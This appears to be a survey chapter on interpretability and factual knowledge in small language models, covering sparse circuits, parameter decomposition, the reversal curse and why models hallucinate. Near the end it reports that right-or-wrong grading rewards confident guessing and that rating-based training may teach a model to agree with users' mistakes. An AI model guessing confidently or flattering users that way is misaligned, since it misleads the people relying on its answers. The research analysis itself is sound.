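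Even so, the trained models show that success depends on the training examples as well as the size of the network. Sums with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random examples. When Zarechnev and Claude included few of them, only about one run in ten learned to add. With many more at the start of training, all three runs of a 74-parameter model succeeded, though three runs are too few to show that this always works.

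Large language models can now write a network's weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for networks that play a version of Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and a ball. Astra wrote each network's weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the networks played well. Only 815 of one network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, while a network trained on the game used nearly all of them. Two AI models translated one of Astra's networks into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

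Nobody can write down a short rule for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks got 50% of the images right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape and 82% for simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit. Hand-set weights work well for rules that people can already write as a program, but the resulting networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method of analysis that succeeds on them may still fail on a network that has learned from examples.

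### Othello boards and planetary orbits

A model may predict well without representing the rule that produced its data. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither a board nor the rules, but almost all the moves the model predicted were legal. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the model's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%.

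A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers so that they represented a board with one disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given stayed the same.

Vafa and colleagues got a different result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The forces the model predicted did not follow the law, and the formulas that best fitted them differed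 from one set of solar systems to another.

The difference may be partly due to what each task requires. The legal moves in Othello depend on where the discs are, so a model needs to keep track of much of the board. An orbit is a smooth, repeating curve, so a model can extend it from earlier positions without calculating any force.

Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the model and checked that the model used it, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it has to learn a related task from a few examples. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model to reconstruct boards, it sometimes got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Its knowledge of the game may therefore be less complete than the probe suggested, and closer to what it needs to predict the next move.

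The orbit result is harder to interpret because it rests on failing to find something. In Li and colleagues' experiments, linear probes had also failed to recover the state of the Othello board when trained to distinguish black discs from white. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that linear probes succeed when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

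## Taking apart a small model trained on ordinary text or code

Researchers know which intermediate results to look for inside a network that has learned addition or Othello, but not inside one trained on ordinary text. Ordinary text also contains far more patterns than a small network has *neurons*, the individual numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices. As a result, one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and a researcher who sees it become active can't tell which one the network is performing.

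### Superposition

The usual explanation is *superposition*: a network can represent more features than it has numbers by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two numbers and has to represent three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products:

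| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are reliable when one feature is active, less reliable when two are, and useless when three are. Overlap therefore works well when few features are active at once, as in text, where each sentence uses only a small share of all possible words and topics.

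Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show what this does to a real one-layer network, which has 2.9 million parameters and represents each of its 4,096 tokens with only 256 numbers. They multiplied out the matrices to get the direct effect of each token on each possible next token. The largest effect of "IN" is to raise the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It exists only because thousands of tokens share the same 256 numbers.

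The model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly. After "IN", attention most favours "ely", the MLP favours "ATION", and the direct path from the current token and its position favours "Mrs". The model predicts the right answer, "E", because all three give it a fairly high score. Someone who read only the largest weights would misunderstand how the model arrives at this answer.

Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model into 331 million such connections and ranked them by their effect on the output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved predictions on average, which leaves tens of millions to explain in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of dividing up the model would leave fewer to explain.

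One common way to divide up a model is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model's own neurons may also be a usable starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

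### Training a model with few connections

A network with few connections is less able to spread a feature over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such networks at OpenAI. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

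The training text was Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Following the example of TinyStories, the researchers made 10 billion tokens of it especially simple and repetitive, while another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. They also gave the network a full table of token pairs, so that it didn't have to use its few weights to memorise them.

The models were tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

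For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. During this search, called *pruning*, the program fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary, or *dense*, models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

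The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are probably simpler than most.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The tokenizer joins an opening quote to the bracket before it, so the string begins with the token `("` or `('`. The first MLP computes two numbers from this token. One is positive for both kinds of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

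A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is. It copies the value to the current position, where a positive value raises the score of the double closing quote and a negative value raises the score of the single one. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so they do little else in the network.

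The circuit for remembering a variable's type works somewhat like an induction head. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. When the name appears again, a second head finds the match and retrieves the type.

### Predicting a failure from the bracket circuit

In the third circuit, the model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. The researchers found that the model first marks each opening bracket. An attention head then gives almost equal weight to every token so far, so its output is an average:

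depth signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far

A second head compares this signal with a threshold and raises the score of the double bracket if the signal is high enough. The weakness is that the average also depends on the length of the text. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the model would do this:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Signal | Closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
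| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors, and the model made both. A long nested list misled it, and an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list made it close the list with two brackets. Both tests are good evidence because the researchers derived them from the circuit and ran the first on the complete model, not just the circuit.

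Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they count brackets in much the same way, but they could fail for other reasons. To prove that they count the same way, someone would have to find the average inside a dense model and change it.

This circuit is much less isolated than the one for quotes. Its six main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 components, with 1,217 edges, to keep the description simple. They doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

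Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, because GPUs are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At that ratio, the $18 rebuild of GPT-2 small would cost between $1,800 and $18,000. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" in *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. The researchers have also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

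They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to its signal for a single quote and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test with colons at the end of lines had a weaker effect.

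### Circuits that the model does not use

A pruned circuit can perform a task without being the mechanism the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI method with two-layer models trained on SimpleStories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was less consistent.

Drori then tried a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can create a behaviour as well as reveal an existing one.

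Another test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was still correct 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. But pruning often produced a circuit that used the second rule and failed on same-gender prompts.

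Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful to the model. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show whether sparse training is useful. They also cast some doubt on the figure of 16 times, because it compares the sizes of pruned circuits. The prediction about long lists is better supported, because it held in the full model.

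### Splitting an ordinary model into parts

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, started with a dense model and divided its existing weights. Their team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They then wrote each of the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers as a sum of simple parts:

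W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers. The first part multiplies the input by v₁ to get a single number, then adds that many copies of u₁ to the output. So v determines what a part responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact.

Countless sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so the researchers needed a way to choose one. They trained a second network to estimate how necessary each part is for each token. Training lowers these estimates as far as possible while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same when any combination of unnecessary parts is switched off, fully or partly.

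The rule covers "any combination" because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but switching off only one changes the prediction. Under the stricter rule, both parts are necessary. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage, a method called *adversarial* testing.

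The researchers allowed up to 38,912 parts, and the finished decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, about 205 were necessary for any one token. To find out how much of the model these parts capture, the researchers measured the loss with different parts switched on:

| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
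| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the decomposed model. With only the parts above 0, the decomposed model is as good as the original was after 11.8% of its training. This sounds much worse than the change in loss, which corresponds to a fall in the typical probability of the right token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The measures differ because loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to undoing almost a fifth of the training.

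Adversarial tests gave worse results. The researchers measured the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the original model's probability for a token and the altered model's. It is 0 when the two probabilities always match. An altered model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8.

| Steps spent searching for a damaging combination | KL divergence |
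|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the search had found a way to make the model perform far worse than random guessing by switching off only parts that were supposed to be unnecessary. Braun and colleagues think the method can become more robust. But they don't want it to withstand every attack, because a strong enough search can also exploit random noise in parts that really are unused, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

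### How many parts it takes to predict "her"

After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Braun and colleagues searched, without adversarial tests, for the fewest parts that could make this prediction and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to "lost" by raising the scores of pronouns.

These six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 89.5%. This is too high, because a faithful account of the model should also reproduce its uncertainty. When an adversarial search chose which of the other parts to switch on, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six parts can produce "her", but they can't counteract other parts that favour different words.

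When the search included adversarial tests, the circuit grew to 150 parts, and "her" still had a probability of 44.3% in the worst case found. The researchers traced only the main paths through this circuit, which were the same two as in the small circuit, so the simple explanation was correct but incomplete. In the full model, switching off one part on the gender path changed the top prediction to "his".

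A part can also span several of the units that researchers usually study, such as attention heads. In the second layer, one pair of parts makes the model attend to recent tokens, and its effect is spread across several heads. One of those heads, studied alone, would look like an ordinary previous-token head, and a researcher would miss part of the mechanism.

As a practical test, Braun and colleagues edited the model by hand to make every emoticon a surprised face, such as ":o". A token like ":" has many other uses, so they couldn't just change what the model predicts after it. They found six parts in one MLP that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, and changed one part's u to point towards "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

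The researchers compared the manual edit with *LoRA*, a standard way to train a small addition to a model's weights. With 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit at the same rate of success. With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on the text around emoticons but worse elsewhere. The manual edit needed no training, but the researchers admit that they picked a task with unusually specialised parts.

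Another way to divide up a dense model is to approximate each matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, did this with less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed for the same accuracy, and their circuits usually had fewer connections. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, after some further training, but only one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. They tested each circuit by fixing everything outside it at average values at the same time, so the test could miss units that cancel each other out.

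### Reading one weight at a time

Most weights in a sparse model are zero, so a researcher might be able to say what each remaining weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in the MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python rules describing those places. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

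To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to restore at least 75% of what the weight contributed to the model's loss. Switching it on only where the rule didn't apply had to restore no more than 25%. A rule that covered more than half of the text didn't count. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
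|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to have an explanation, but almost none of those explanations passed the repeated tests. Without those tests, the dense models would have looked far more readable than they are. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful because they share a design and a training text.

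One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had different rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The Python rules could also refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that depends on meaning, or on whether a string is still open, would fail the test even if it had a simple purpose.

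### Whether this explains enough to be useful

All this work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They mention Google DeepMind's decision to give less priority to sparse autoencoders as evidence of doubts within the field.

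Their essay came out before the sparse models and the Goodfire decomposition. The newer results mostly support them, if the standard is how much of a model anyone can explain. In the most readable model tested, 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. In a model smaller than GPT-2 small, predicting one pronoun involves about 150 parts, most of which nobody has traced. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

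Studying the bracket circuit helped researchers find an error that dense models also make, which contradicts the stronger claim that the field has provided no insight into behaviour. However, it is a minor error in small models, and a programmer might have noticed it by trying a few long lists, without looking inside the model.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that the number of successes is growing quickly. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, concedes more in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from complete reverse engineering towards practical safety problems on which it can measure progress.

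In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the original goal, arguing that knowing the mechanism helps most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour and outside tests can't easily distinguish them. Drori's two pronoun rules, for example, both fitted every prompt with names of opposite genders. But prompts with two names of the same gender did distinguish the rules, while the circuit found inside the model often pointed to the wrong one. Gao's argument therefore depends on methods that can reliably identify the mechanism a model uses. The adversarial tests show that researchers don't yet have such methods, even for a model with 67 million parameters.

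## Testing how facts are stored, lost and invented

To study how a model handles facts, researchers need to know which facts were in its training data, how they were worded and how often they appeared. They can't know this for a model trained on web text. If such a model correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on biographies of invented people.

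A program generated 100,000 fictional people. It gave each one a unique name, a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer, and the city of the employer's headquarters. It wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. The program chose Anya's university independently of the birth date, so a model can't infer one from the other and must have stored the university to name it correctly.

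### Reciting a fact and using it

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 small from scratch on one biography per person. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" On the same questions about the other half, it was right only 9.7% of the time. A 682-million-parameter network also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

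Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The five reworded and shuffled versions contained no new facts. To find out why they helped, the researchers fitted probes, like those that recovered Othello boards, at several points in each biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed just after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time, while one placed just before the employer's name was almost always right. The model had evidently learned to link the employer to the preceding sentences, as in "the person born on October 2, 1996 who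 studied at MIT works for Meta", or something like it, and a question that gives only the name doesn't include those details.

In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probe found nearly every fact as soon as the name was complete. The birth date fits this pattern, since it always came straight after the name in the fixed order and even the model trained on single biographies answered a third of the questions about it.

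Large models rarely fail this badly, and the experiments suggest two reasons. Web text contains questions and answers alongside biographies, and when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the two from the start of training, accuracy reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Web text also describes famous people in many ways, and varying the biographies of some invented people improved answers about the others too. Facts are probably most at risk in documents that appear in a single form, such as a technical manual. The researchers recommend rewriting such documents before pretraining, because fine-tuning is often too late.

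### How many facts fit in a model

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n options takes log₂ n bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure how much a model knows. These are the facts about one person:

| Fact | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
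| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Follows from employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

If a model gives the right employer a probability of only 50%, it is missing one bit, so the researchers credit it with 7.04 bits instead of 8.04. They also count the information in the names. There are 160 million possible names, so knowing which N of them occur takes about log₂(160 million / N) bits per person.

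Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each appeared 100 times. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.

A model with 10 million parameters should therefore hold about 20 million bits. With 355,000 people, each name takes 8.8 bits and each person 56.4 bits in all, which adds up to 20 million. The same calculation gives the other rows below, if the ratios hold at this size:

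| Training | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 355,000 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 174,000 |
| 100 times, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| The same, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 | 85,000 |

The effect of junk is the most relevant to real training because most web pages contain few facts worth storing. The marker on useful text works like a web address at the top of a page. The model learns to store more from the marked text, even though nothing in the training data states that this text is useful.

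Allen-Zhu and Li found that wide and deep networks with equal numbers of parameters could store about the same amount of factual knowledge, although Eldan and Li had suggested that such knowledge depends more on width than on depth. Removing the MLP layers made no difference to capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so attention layers can store facts too. When each fact appeared only 100 times, networks without MLP layers stored at least a third less.

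Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). At that rate, their 10-million-parameter model would hold 36 million bits, or about 11 million random digits. The two studies measure different things, so this doesn't mean the model could hold 650,000 of the invented people.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random data, which has no patterns to learn, so every bit that makes the data easier to predict counts as memorised. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how sentences work and what the universities are called, and the 2-bit figure leaves this out. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, likewise attributes the gap to generalisation. The amount of training may also contribute.

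Morris and colleagues separate what a model trained on ordinary text stores about its particular training set from what it stores about the process that produced the text. As the training set grew, models memorised more until they reached their capacity, then memorised less of the particular text and generalised more.

### How facts are learned and overwritten

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model with 44 million parameters learned facts from similar biographies during training. They tested the model on each person's facts using wordings it had not seen for that person.

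The model first learned which answers were common. Its loss then stopped falling at the level expected of a model that had learned the possible employers but not who works where. It learned about individuals only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The researchers suspected that attention was the bottleneck. Until the model learns to attend to a person's name when it has to give their employer, errors in its answer do little to correct what it stores about that name. To test this, they trained a new network from random parameters but gave it the attention weights of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new network had no plateau, which is good evidence that attention was the cause.

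The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because the model could learn from the more common people where to attend. The model also knew more facts at the end if it trained on a small group first and then on everyone. This may partly explain why the famous people in Allen-Zhu and Li's work helped the model with the others.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on names that were not in the training text. It began giving false answers about these unknown people at the same time as it began giving correct answers about known ones. Before then, it had assigned probabilities to employers in proportion to how common they were, which is the best possible prediction for an unknown person. As it learned to give known people a specific employer, it started doing the same for unknown people. Its confidence was lower for unknown people on average, so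 it did partly distinguish them from known ones. But its training text contained no examples where the right answer was "I don't know".

When the researchers later fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover this knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention weights hardly changed, and a small MLP without attention showed the same behaviour, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the MLP layers.

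Readers can start a similar experiment with a smaller set of facts. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fine-tunes a model on false answers to the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, then on correct answers to some of them. Testing the model on the remaining sums shows whether it recovers only the correct answers it practised. The software can also train a model on answers that follow a rule, such as adding 18 to every sum, and compare it with a model trained on answers that follow no rule.

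### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this the *reversal curse* in 2023. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

Web pages about Tom Cruise are far more common than pages about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which weakens that comparison. Using invented people avoids this problem. A companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested models trained from scratch on the biographies. The models could give a person's birth date and employer, but their accuracy was close to zero when a question listed these facts and asked for the name.

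The usual explanation is that the loss trains the model in only one direction. In "Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton", training raises the probability of "Princeton" after the name, but the model never has to predict the name from "Princeton". The probe results fit this explanation, because they showed that the facts were stored at the name. A network can raise the score of "Princeton" after "Anya Briar Forger" without having any part that raises the score of the name after "Princeton". Wang and Sun suggested a further cause in 2025: a transformer may represent the same person differently when it reads the name and when it has to produce it.

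The simplest fix is to write the facts in both directions. Allen-Zhu and Li mention studies in which rewriting the training text made reversed questions easier for models to answer. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which also helped. These methods add the missing direction to the training text, but they don't teach a model to reverse a fact it has seen in only one direction.

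Another approach is to train a model that doesn't always predict from left to right. LLaDA, a 2025 model that fills in hidden tokens in any order, was better than GPT-4o at recalling the previous line of a Chinese poem. However, training in both directions doesn't guarantee that a model can use its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a network that, like Google's BERT, fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It could answer questions about the invented people only if the answer was one word or several independent words.

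Models have much less trouble when the prompt contains the fact, because attention can find "Princeton" in the text and copy the name beside it. The reversal curse is therefore mainly a limit on how models retrieve facts from their parameters, and doesn't show that they can't understand that a relation works both ways.

### An invented name and a false birthday

In the notes to microgpt, Karpathy claims that the model inventing the name "karia" is the same phenomenon as ChatGPT confidently stating a false fact, because both outputs are plausible completions that happen not to be real and the model "has no concept of truth". According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he has called language models "dream machines" and regards hallucination as their great strength.

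Microgpt and ChatGPT both produce text by sampling from probabilities. But microgpt's purpose is to make up new names, so an invented name like "karia" is a success. Karpathy's account also doesn't explain why ChatGPT gets Einstein's birthday right but a little-known scientist's wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

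The argument uses an estimate from Alan Turing. Suppose a text states 1,000 birthdays, counting repeats, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next statement would be about someone new is then roughly 200/1,000, or 20%. A base model learns to imitate the text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should also belong to people whose birthdays were not in the text. Nothing else reveals these dates, so the model will get about 364 in 365 of them wrong.

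The facts that appear once are only a way to estimate how many are missing. The model may have memorised every one of them. For questions with a single right answer and no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements about people who appear once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of statements in the training text. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a mismatch of this kind raises the loss. With s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum is:

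| Statements in the training text | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The guarantee therefore says nothing about a data set as small as 100,000 statements, although 20% may still be a good estimate.

The formula also assumes that people ask about the same things the training text discusses. Most people in the training text of Zucchet and colleagues' model appeared many times, so s was small, but the model still gave false answers about people who weren't in the text. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of difference between training and use as a separate cause of errors. They also list false statements in the training text and models badly suited to a task, such as counting letters in tokens.

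A model can produce new statements that are true when they follow a pattern it has learned. The network that learned modular addition correctly answered nearly all the sums left out of its training. Those answers were as new to it as "karia" was to microgpt, but it had a method for computing them. Karpathy's comparison holds for birthdays and other arbitrary facts, but not for statements that a model can work out.

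### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nanochat's reinforcement learning scores answers the same way.

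They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. These are the expected scores for answering:

| Threshold | Penalty | Model is 30% sure | Model is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
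| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first three cases and decline in the fourth.

The reasoning about scores is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different marking schemes to see how much hallucination would fall. A small model would be enough for a first test. Two copies of nanochat could go through the same reinforcement learning, except that only one would be penalized for wrong answers. The main difficulty would be getting the model to say "I don't know" some of the time before this training begins, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does.

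Human ratings influence post-training as well as test scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings may learn to confirm a user's mistake even when it would answer the question correctly in a neutral test.

### Whether false statements are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. This suggests that a model could avoid hallucinating by matching the text less closely.

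Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework depends on whether the model gives any probability to statements outside its training text, which they call *innovation*. A model that never innovates never hallucinates. One that does innovate will almost certainly hallucinate, even if it gives up calibration or is trained on more text.

This result comes close to proving Karpathy's claim, but only under certain assumptions. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination. The proof also assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for sums, because anyone who can add can tell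 which unseen sums are true.

Xu and colleagues proved that no computable model can match every computable function. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) cites this proof and calls hallucination an inevitable consequence of the transformer's design. But the proof covers all computer programs, so it can't show that transformers are worse than any other kind of program.

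Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be little use as a general assistant, but it shows that the choice is between being wrong and sometimes declining to answer. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues don't count declining to answer.

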